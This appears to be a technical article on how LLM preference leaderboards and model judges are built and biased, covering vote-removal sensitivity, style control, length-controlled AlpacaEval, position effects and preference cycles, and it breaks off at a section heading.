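Focusing on the clearest prompts can also change what a test measures. If A wins 60% of votes on code and B wins 60% on poetry, the two are even overall when both types of prompt are equally common. A test that keeps only the code prompts would correctly detect a preference for A on code, but it wouldn't show that users prefer A in general.

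Lee also suggests using curated prompts such as MT-Bench's, saying they produce larger margins, but in Lee's own data the median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than on Arena (32.1), and the closest pairs were closer too. Preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, though, by a factor of about 1.5. That reduces the number of votes needed when each prompt gets several votes, but not when every vote has a new prompt, because the variance of a single vote is p(1 − p) however much preferences vary between prompts.

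### Removing two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that changing the leader in a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes required removing only two votes, or 0.003%.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method uses a shortcut.

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and pair the leader with each other model, starting with the closest.
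2. For each vote, calculate how much the gap between the two models would change if that vote counted slightly less. Calculus gives this from the original fit.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Refit the model to the remaining votes. If the order has changed, stop. Otherwise, try the next pair.

The refit in step 4 ensures that every reported change of leader is real, but the method can miss some changes because step 2 is an approximation. Checking first place and the top five in a set of about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

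The two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, which was in second place, to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. (One passage in the paper gives the two models' original order the other way round, but removing a model's losses can only help it.)

Unexpected losses have the most influence because a Bradley–Terry fit matches each model's expected wins to its actual wins. A model that loses when it had a 95% chance of winning falls 0.95 wins short of expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model. Even so, removing such an unexpected loss from a model with 5,000 votes would raise its rating by only about 0.2 points. The two GPT-4 versions must therefore have had almost identical ratings, and no confidence interval would have separated them.

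| Data | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
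| MT-Bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the MT-Bench ranking is robust because its annotators are experts and its questions are carefully written. The rest of the table makes this doubtful. The MT-Bench ranking is also robust when a model casts the votes, and the tennis ranking is robust without any annotators, while the basketball ranking is fragile even though nobody disputes who won a game. A simpler explanation is the size of the leader's lead. MT-Bench has only six models, and the researchers found that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores.

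With just two models, the share of votes that has to go is about 2δ, however many votes there are. Random error, by contrast, shrinks as votes accumulate, so the two checks can disagree in either direction:

- If A beats B by 520 votes to 480, reversing the order takes the removal of 41 of A's wins, or 4.1% of the votes. By this measure the result is sturdier than MT-Bench's, but A's lead is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.
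- If A wins by 502,000 to 498,000, removing 0.4% of the votes reverses the order. But the lead is 4 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Removing votes at random changes the ranking much less, because most of the effects cancel out. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial.

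Removing a few chosen votes can also change ranks based on confidence intervals. Under the rule LMArena used before rank spreads, removing 29 of the 57,477 votes changed which models shared first place. Any rule with a cut-off has this weakness when a model is close to it.

The method also identifies a few votes worth reading. GPT-5.1 judged both of the influential Chatbot Arena votes to be atypical of what users prefer. Reading such votes might reveal a misclick or a broken reply, but deleting them just because they are influential would bias the ranking. A strong model does sometimes give the worse answer, and the ranking should count those losses.

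## Adjusting for length, formatting and position

More votes make a ranking more certain, but they don't show why voters preferred one answer to another. Greater length, neat bullet points, a cheerful tone or a place on the left of the screen can win an answer votes without adding anything to its content. Some leaderboards therefore include these features in the rating model to estimate their effects separately from the AI models' scores.

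### What wins votes besides content

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that appear during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw rates, so they would overstate the effect of length if better models also write more.

Dekoninck and colleagues separated the two by estimating the effects of several features together with the models' ratings, using a public set of Arena votes. The table gives the effect of a typical difference between two answers.

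| Feature | Effect on rating |
|---|---|
| Greater length | +41 points |
| Easier reading | +11 |
| More positive sentiment | +8 |
| Position on the screen | +3 |
| More repetition | −5 |
| More formal language | −15 |

At the time, the first and tenth models on Arena were 50 points apart, so length alone could account for most of a gap that size.

Answers with a positive tone also tend to win. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to label the tone of answers from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

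### Style control, with one pair worked through

Style control extends the Bradley–Terry model by adding one term for each style feature:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is a coefficient measuring how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A single fit to all the votes estimates both the scores and the coefficients.

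LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method on Chatbot Arena with four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference is

z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

which LMSYS then rescales so that the coefficients of different features can be compared. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

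Suppose we compare a long-winded model, V, with a terse one, T, 1,000 times. On half the prompts, both write 500 tokens. On the other half, V writes 700 and T writes 300.

| Prompts | V's wins | V's win rate | Log-odds | V's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 275 of 500 | 55% | 0.20 | 35 points |
| V writes 700 tokens, T writes 300 | 325 of 500 | 65% | 0.62 | 108 points |
| All | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 0.41 | 70 points |

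An ordinary fit puts V 70 points ahead. Adding a term for length reduces V's lead to 35 points, which is its lead when the lengths are equal. The length term accounts for the remaining 0.42 of log-odds on the second set of prompts. The length difference there is 0.4, so the coefficient is 0.42/0.4, or 1.05. If the standard deviation of length differences across all battles were 0.25, the rescaled difference would be 1.6 and the coefficient 0.26.

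V has lost half its lead, but it still wins 60% of the votes. A gap on a style-controlled leaderboard predicts the win rate for answers of equal length and formatting, and the actual win rate can be quite different.

### Arena's coefficients and rank changes

In this example, γ came from a single pair. On Arena, it comes from all the battles and is the same for every model. The middle column below shows the results when LMSYS left length out.

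| Feature | All four features, August 2024 | Formatting only, August 2024 | With tone and emoji added, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

If one rescaled unit is a standard deviation, the first length coefficient corresponds to 43 points and the list coefficient to only 5. Formatting looks more important when length is left out, because long answers tend to have more formatting. The tone coefficients were also small, from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive. Much of the 64% win rate of very positive answers over neutral ones therefore probably comes from other differences between the answers or the models. LMArena (2025) found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

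Some models' ranks changed a lot in August 2024:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both adjustments its overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first on hard prompts. When LMArena added adjustments for tone and emoji in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

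In 2024 style control was an alternative to the ordinary ranking. *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the site LLM Reference, labels it the default view of the text leaderboard for 28 October 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

### Why Arena turned it off for search

On 26 August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard, where models search the web before answering. It had noticed that style affects votes differently in search than in chat, and wanted to study those effects first.

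Using votes from that spring, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Search Arena* a length coefficient of 0.334 across all search prompts but only 0.156 for prompts that asked for a fact. If these coefficients are also per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer gains 27 points on a factual question, but an adjustment based on all prompts would subtract 58.

Search answers also have citations, which the four chat features don't cover. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. In about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters seem to have rewarded citations with little regard to relevance. Adjusting for the number of citations would remove the reward for supporting citations as well as irrelevant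 ones.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Arena's method had a precedent in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a model judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of one baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They predicted the judge's verdicts from three terms:

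log-odds of beating the baseline = model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction

The tanh function flattens out, so beyond a certain point extra length makes little difference. The last term accounts for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the middle term to zero, calculated the probability of a win on each instruction and averaged the results.

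Length control made the benchmark much harder to game. Before the adjustment, the baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. Length control changed these win rates to 51.6% and 41.9%. It also raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, from 29.0% to 40.4%.

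With the length adjustment, the win rates' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking did not control for style at the time, so the higher correlation doesn't show that length no longer affected the adjusted win rates. Probably the judge had favoured long answers even more than people did, and the adjustment removed the excess.

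Length control also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The fitted model then attributed the losses to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

An unintended problem arises when a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's. AlpacaEval estimates φ separately for each model, so it then has almost no evidence of how that model would do at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the benchmark doesn't check for this. Arena's shared coefficient can be estimated from other models' answers too, but it assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

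AlpacaEval is now outdated for ranking leading models. Its baseline dates from November 2023, and today's best models would presumably beat it on nearly every instruction, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Its method of adjusting for length has lasted longer, since LMSYS cited it when introducing style control.

### Screen position and the company behind the earlier turns

When it started counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats in May 2026, Arena corrected for their lean towards the left-hand answer and for a second bias, an advantage for models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. It added a term for each to the fits for text, vision, search and documents. With A on the left, the new terms can be written as

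log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + style terms + λd + κ(c_A − c_B)

where d is 1 for an inserted comparison and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 for a model from the same company as the earlier turns and 0 for any other. Arena didn't give the sizes of λ and κ. If the left-hand answer won 53% of inserted comparisons between equal models, λ would be 0.12, or 21 points. That would be far more than the 3 points, with a margin of error of 2.4, that Dekoninck and colleagues found for position in older Arena votes.

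Random placement mostly cancels out the lean to the left, but not the company effect, because some companies' models are more popular in ordinary chats and so write more of the earlier turns. Suppose the company effect is worth 20 points, and company X wrote the earlier turns in 40% of inserted comparisons while company Y wrote them in 5%. X's models would gain about 8 points on average in these votes, and Y's about 1.

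An early sign of this effect appeared in battle mode in 2025. When a user continues after a vote, the next two models see the winning answer as part of the conversation. LMArena found that Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash declined less when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed. A model may continue more smoothly from text like its own, or a voter who liked one answer from a company may like the next one too. Scale AI's leaderboard has a similar term for the model the user was already talking to.

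### Is style part of quality?

Hardly anyone would object to removing the effect of an answer's position on the screen, because position isn't part of the answer. But length and formatting can make an answer more useful. Someone assembling a wardrobe needs numbered steps, and someone choosing between three phones may find a table most helpful. If voters prefer such answers because they are easier to use, style control takes credit away from a model for doing its job well. LMSYS acknowledges a similar problem with reasoning questions, where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better.

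Scale AI's adjustment for loading time raises the same difficulty. Slower answers won more often, perhaps because users took the wait as a sign of careful work. But models that reason before answering are slower, and in Scale AI's data the reasoning versions of Claude beat the non-reasoning ones on harder prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and may have removed some of the credit it earned for better answers.

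Some evidence also suggests that length is a proxy for content. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 votes by 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions. Their model included length, citations and the share of each answer's content that the other answer lacked. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised the win rate by 4.2 percentage points, while the same increase in length changed it by −1.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. These judges were experts who could open the cited sources, so ordinary voters may behave differently. The measure of unique content also doesn't distinguish useful additions from irrelevant ones.

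The best argument for adjusting is that voters reward things that don't help them, such as irrelevant citations. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, tested this by deliberately writing flaws into answers. Judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Length is also easy to add, so if it wins votes, developers have a reason to train models to pad their answers, and users then have more to read for the same information.

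The votes alone don't show how much of the length effect is padding. In the V and T example, V won 65% of the votes when it wrote 700 tokens to T's 300. Those prompts may have needed an explanation that T left out, in which case a 300-token answer from V would have left it out too and lost many of the votes. Or V may have repeated itself and impressed voters with the bulk, in which case cutting the repetition would have improved its answers but lost it votes. Either way, V has the same 325 wins and style control makes the same deduction. Style control can also deduct too little. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, long answers will often be bad, and the coefficient will understate how much voters like length for its own sake.

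An experiment could separate these explanations by showing voters two versions of the same answer, one longer but with no added information. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but LMArena's work on tone the following year was still observational.

Until such trials exist, the choice of leaderboard depends on how someone will use the model. The unadjusted ranking is more useful to a person who will read the answers as they come, since its votes are for answers as the models write them. A developer who will specify length and format in the instructions has more use for the adjusted one. If a model's rank differs greatly between the two, it is worth asking the model for shorter or plainer answers and checking whether they are still good.

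## Using a language model as the judge

In the human votes that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, an output's position on the screen made a difference of only about 3 rating points. Position can matter far more when a language model is the judge, so careful evaluations have the model judge each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual rule, under which an output wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a contradiction counts as a tie. The paper also describes judging each pair once in random order, as Arena does with human voters, which takes half as many judgments.

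### What swapping does to 100 pairs

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 prompts. On 60 it picks whichever output comes first, and on the other 40 it goes by content, preferring A on 30 and B on 10. A wins 90 of the 100 comparisons if its output always comes first, but only 30 if B's does. Under the swap rule, A has 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties, which is a win rate of 60% if ties count as half-wins.

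A judge that went by content every time, and preferred A in the same proportion, would give A 75%.

| Pairs decided by position | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's win rate | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 191 points |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70% | 147 points |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60% | 70 points |

If c is the share of contradictions and w is the win rate on the remaining pairs, the reported win rate is 50% + (1 − c) × (w − 50%). Models keep their order as their win rates move towards 50% if c is the same for all of them, but c may differ between models. Suppose model X has a w of 70% against a baseline and contradictions on 10% of pairs, while model Y has a w of 75% and contradictions on 40%. X then ranks above Y, with a reported win rate of 68% against 65%.

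Dropping the contradictions would put Y ahead again. Dropping them is right if they have nothing to do with the outputs. But if the judge chooses by position mainly when two outputs are close in quality, Y's contradictions are evidence that Y is often close to the baseline, and dropping them exaggerates its lead.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) settles contradictions at random instead. In the 100-pair example, this leaves A's expected win rate at 60% but raises the standard error from 3.0 to 4.9 points.

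### Telling the ties apart

A tie under the swap rule can mean that the judge found the outputs equal, or that it changed its mind.

| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Recorded as | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A wins | The judge prefers A |
| Tie | Tie | Tie | The judge finds them equal |
| A | B | Tie | It picked the first output twice |
| B | A | Tie | It picked the second output twice |
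| A | Tie | Tie | It leans slightly towards A |

Only the second row is good evidence that the outputs are equal. Model judges often give few such verdicts. The 21 judges that *DIAL* (2026) retained called a tie in 6.6% of 321,668 judgments on its largest set of prompts.

Some contradictions come from noise rather than position. A judge that tossed a coin each time would contradict itself on half of all pairs, choosing whichever output came first both times in a quarter of pairs and whichever came second both times in another quarter. An imbalance between those two counts therefore indicates a position effect. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and found that it favoured the first answer in 30% of pairs and the second in 5%. If noise accounts for about 5% of pairs in each direction, position accounts for the remaining 25%.

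Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the outputs affects their verdicts. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had a disagreement score of 12.6 on Chinese after the outputs were swapped, compared with 51.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran four judges in both orders and found that a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first. The shift differed between models and reached 25 points for one.

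In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) calls position bias negligible in five judges, but tested it with pairs of identical answers. A judge can pass that test by detecting that the texts match. The 2023 judges also called identical answers a tie every time, yet order strongly affected their verdicts on answers that were merely similar. Soumik's own results show that order affected at least one judge's verdicts. With a minimal prompt and the swap rule, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8% of pairs. When it was prompted to reason step by step and mark five criteria first, the tie rate fell to 12.5%, mostly because its two verdicts contradicted each other less often.

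### Agreement with people, with and without ties

How ties are counted greatly affects how closely a judge seems to agree with people. On the first turn of MT-Bench's two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time in 2023 when ties were included and contradictory verdicts were counted as ties, and 85% of the time when only decisive votes were included. The experts agreed with each other 63% of the time under the first rule and 81% under the second. Random votes would agree 33% of the time under the first rule, which allows three options, and 50% under the second, which allows two.

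The second method hides differences between judges, as the results of Zheng and colleagues on Arena votes show.

| Judge in 2023 | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, decisive votes only | Votes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

Claude-v1 looks almost as good as GPT-4 when ties are excluded, but this removes more than half of its comparisons, including every one on which it contradicted itself. Including ties is also flawed, because a contradiction then counts as agreement whenever the person called a tie. Judging from the table, shared ties made up nearly a quarter of Claude-v1's agreements with people and about a seventh of GPT-4's.

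Without the swap, agreement on decisive votes can be much lower. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged each pair once, in random order, and called a tie on only 4.25% of queries. It picked the same winner as the voter 2,298 times and the opposite one 1,102 times, which is 68% agreement. These counts include the judge's least certain verdicts, which a swap would have removed, though the lower agreement may also reflect more closely matched models.

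Soumik tested five judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Sun, Huang and colleagues (*DSArena*, 2026) compared three judges' verdicts with 500 votes by people who had submitted their own data and received two complete analyses. Ai and colleagues tested eight judges on the placement of advertisements.

| Study | Judges | Answers compared | Agreement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik, one run | Five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o | A, B, tie | 58–66% | 33% |
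| Soumik, best method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, B, tie | 71% | 33% |
| Ai and colleagues | Best single judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | A, B, tie | 48–50% | 33% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, MiMo V2.6 Pro | A, B | 66–67% | 50% |

Judges may have kept improving since 2023 without these figures showing it. On MT-Bench, people agree with each other only about 65% of the time when ties count, so a better judge has little room to score higher. For the data-analysis votes, agreement between people can't be measured, because only one person voted on each pair.

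The three judges also ranked the data-analysis models differently from people, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.64. Some of that mismatch is noise, since 500 votes among 12 models gives each model only about 83. But people also favored figures more than the judges did, choosing the report with more of them 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges. In 37 comparisons where one report had better figures and the other was more correct, the judges chose the more correct one in 68–78% of cases and people in 41%. This is weaker evidence that people undervalue correctness than it would otherwise be, because the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct.

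Pooling judges may not help much. A majority vote of the eight judges in the advertising study matched human judgments less well than Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on human preferences. Five of the strongest judges agreed with each other more than with the rest, so their votes were not independent.

The tie rule also explains why swapping can appear to make a judge worse. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, Soumik found that swapping cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%. When the judge's two verdicts contradicted each other, the pair was scored as a tie, which always counted as wrong even though the judge had been right in one order. Half credit for those ties would give exactly the judge's average accuracy over the two orders.

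### Probabilities and five-step verdicts

A hard vote counts a slight preference for A the same as a nearly certain one. Some models report a probability for each possible answer, which preserves the difference. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) combines the probabilities for "A", "B" and "tie" from both orders.

Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 60% to A, 20% to B and 20% to a tie when A comes first, and 35%, 45% and 20% when B comes first. The most likely verdict is A in the first order and B in the second, so the swap rule records a tie. Adding half the tie probability to A's probability gives A 0.70 in the first order and 0.45 in the second, for an average of 0.575. Averaging this figure over all prompts gives A's win rate.

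A win rate averaged from the judge's probabilities depends on how confident the judge tends to be. A judge that gave A a probability of 0.6 on every prompt would produce a 60% win rate, even though all its hard votes would go to A. The probabilities need to be checked against human votes before they can be read as the share of people who would prefer A. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities.

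Any judge can use a five-point scale to compare two answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline on hard prompts from Arena users. The judge first writes its own answer, then rates answer A as much better than, slightly better than, about equal to, slightly worse than or much worse than answer B. It compares each pair in both orders.

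According to Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. *Before the Action* (2026) uses equal steps, giving A 1 win if A is much better, 0.75 if A is slightly better, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 if B is slightly better and 0 if B is much better. Suppose 100 verdicts contain 10 "much better" for A, 30 "slightly better" for A, 20 ties, 20 "slightly better" for B and 20 "much better" for B.

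| Rule | Calculation | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | (40 + 10) / 100 | 50% |
| Equal steps | (10 + 22.5 + 10 + 5) / 100 | 47.5% |
| Arena-Hard's weights | (30 + 30 + 10) / 160 | 43.8% |

*SP^2DPO* (2026) reports the win rate and how often each of the five verdicts occurred, so readers can weight the verdicts as they prefer.

Averaging the verdicts from the two orders also changes what counts as a tie. If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers A in the other, the average favours A, but the result is a tie under the strict swap rule. When calculating a confidence interval, 500 prompts judged in both orders still count as 500 observations, not 1,000.

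Yorke used Arena-Hard's 500 prompts to test how repeatable a language model's verdicts are. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers several times with identical instructions and its randomness setting at zero. The total score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed between win, loss and tie on 21.2% of prompts. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of all prompts. The small changes in total score were enough to rank the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in three identical runs.

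Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When the judge had to give a verdict without reasoning and didn't receive several of the usual instructions, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and the score fell by 4.1 points. Outcomes were also more repeatable, with only 5.6% changing between runs, but a judge can be consistent just because it calls many ties.

### Whether comparing is better than scoring

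Shah and colleagues found that people were more accurate when they compared items than when they scored them separately. Several experiments suggest the same is true of model judges. In the GenArena study, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct judge edited images both ways. It agreed with human choices 58.3% of the time when it scored images separately and 83.7% of the time when it compared them. Its consistency over five runs rose from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The ranking's correlation with LMArena's also rose, from 0.36 to 0.86, but most of the separate scores in that test came from other papers, so the scoring format was not the only difference.

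Anand asked whether a different judge would find the same differences between models. Let V be the variance in results that comes from real differences between models, and D the variance that comes from judges disagreeing about particular models. With one judge, reliability can't exceed V / (V + D), however many prompts are used, because more prompts don't reduce D. When six current judges scored MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, this ceiling was 0.80. When four judges compared answers with a baseline, V was 0.0801 and D was 0.0011, giving a ceiling of 0.99.

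The comparison figure comes from only 11 models, which were easy to separate because they ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini. Even a D of 0.0011 matters for close models. By Anand's formula, the smallest difference in win rate that one judge could reliably establish, even with unlimited prompts, is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 points. That is larger than the median improvement of 7 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons Anand collected. Highly reliable judges can also be wrong, since they can all share the same bias.

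Tripathi and colleagues found that judges are easier to mislead when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. They took the losing answer from MT-Bench pairs and had another model make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. Four open models then judged the pairs again. The rewritten answers reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judges compared answers, and 9% when they scored them separately. Giving the three lowest-ranked models a more assertive style moved them well up an Elo ranking based on comparisons.

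In a second test, both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. The judges gave them identical scores in 85–93% of cases but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

This resistance to style comes partly from the coarseness of scores. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 7 isn't swayed by a confident tone, but it also misses small real improvements. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave equal scores to many pairs and then usually picked the better answer when it saw both together. But coarseness isn't the whole explanation. When an assertive answer broke one or two formatting instructions, judges that scored answers recognised the better one about as often as before, while judges that compared answers did much worse.

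The judges' tasks also differed between the studies. A judge can check whether an answer uses three paragraphs by looking at that answer alone, and a second answer can only distract from this. There is no such fixed standard for which of two images looks better. It makes sense to have a judge check definite requirements on each output separately and use comparison for overall quality. The open models in the style tests had at most 72 billion parameters, so current judges may be harder to fool.

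### Labels, authorship and other readers' opinions

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested what else can shift a judge's preference when the texts stay the same. They studied Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, three models that return a choice and its probabilities without written reasoning. The table shows by how many percentage points each cue changed the probability of choosing a summary.

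| Cue attached to the summary | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position instead of second | −6.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Label B instead of A | −0.5 | +8.2 | −1.4 |
| "Human" author instead of "AI" | +13.7 | +32.1 | +7.0 |
| Preferred by 80% of readers instead of 20% | +12.7 | +7.1 | +22.6 |

The researchers invented the authors and the reader figures. Swapping the order can cancel the effects of position and label, because each text appears in both positions and under both labels. It can't cancel the effects of the invented authors and reader figures, because those claims move with the text. An evaluator also can't assume which position or label a model will favour. Clef Flash, for example, favoured label B for summaries but label A for jokes.

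Perplexity Decider changed at most 0.08% of its choices when it received the same request again, but reversing the reader figures changed its choice on 40% of pairs of jokes. On 68% of pairs of chatbot responses, Clef Flash picked the same response whether it was asked which was more helpful or which was less helpful.

All three also tended to avoid ties. On 187 pairs where most human raters found neither joke funnier, the judges chose "no preference" only 10% to 47% of the time, even with that option listed last.

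### Checks before trusting a model judge

These checks need a few hundred pairs that resemble the prompts and models in the real comparison.

1. **Run both orders and keep every verdict.** Report agreed ties separately from contradictions, and count how many contradictions favoured the first output and how many the second. Of the papers with judged comparisons that Anand audited, only 16% controlled for order.
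2. **Repeat the run without changing anything.** This shows how much of the disagreement between orders is noise. Make sure the repeats are real. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.
3. **Compare the judge with people.** Give agreement with and without ties, and state how many votes remain. Have two people judge some of the same pairs, since their agreement shows what score is realistic. With 300 decisive votes, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points.
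4. **Change the style without changing the content.** Add headings, padding or a more confident tone to the losing answers and count how many then win. Soumik found that four of five judges preferred formatted text over the same content in plain prose 73–97% of the time, against 57% for two human annotators. A length adjustment won't remove a preference for formatting or tone.
5. **Remove names, authors and earlier ratings from what the judge sees.** Then ask which output is worse on a sample of pairs, to check that the judge is answering the question.
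6. **Try a second judge and a reworded prompt.** If the models change places, the order depends on the choice of judge or wording, and more prompts won't settle it.

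## When one score per model misleads

If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, a rating model with one score per AI model requires A to beat C at 4 to 1. Nothing obliges voters to behave this way. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank three models as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three equal groups of voters rank models A, B and C differently. Group 1 ranks them A, B, C, group 2 ranks them B, C, A, and group 3 ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 2 to 1, and B beats C by 2 to 1. Under Elo, those two results imply that A beats C by 4 to 1, but A actually loses to C by 2 to 1. If all pairs meet equally often, each model wins half its votes, so all three get the same score. The scores then predict an even split for every pair, when each pair actually splits 67 to 33, and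 collecting more votes doesn't correct the error.

Each voter in this example is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are pooled. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's choices can form cycles in the same way, when its repeated answers come from several orderings that are each consistent. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers to questions, model judges produced cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random verdicts would form a cycle in at least a quarter of cases.

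### Cycles in Arena votes

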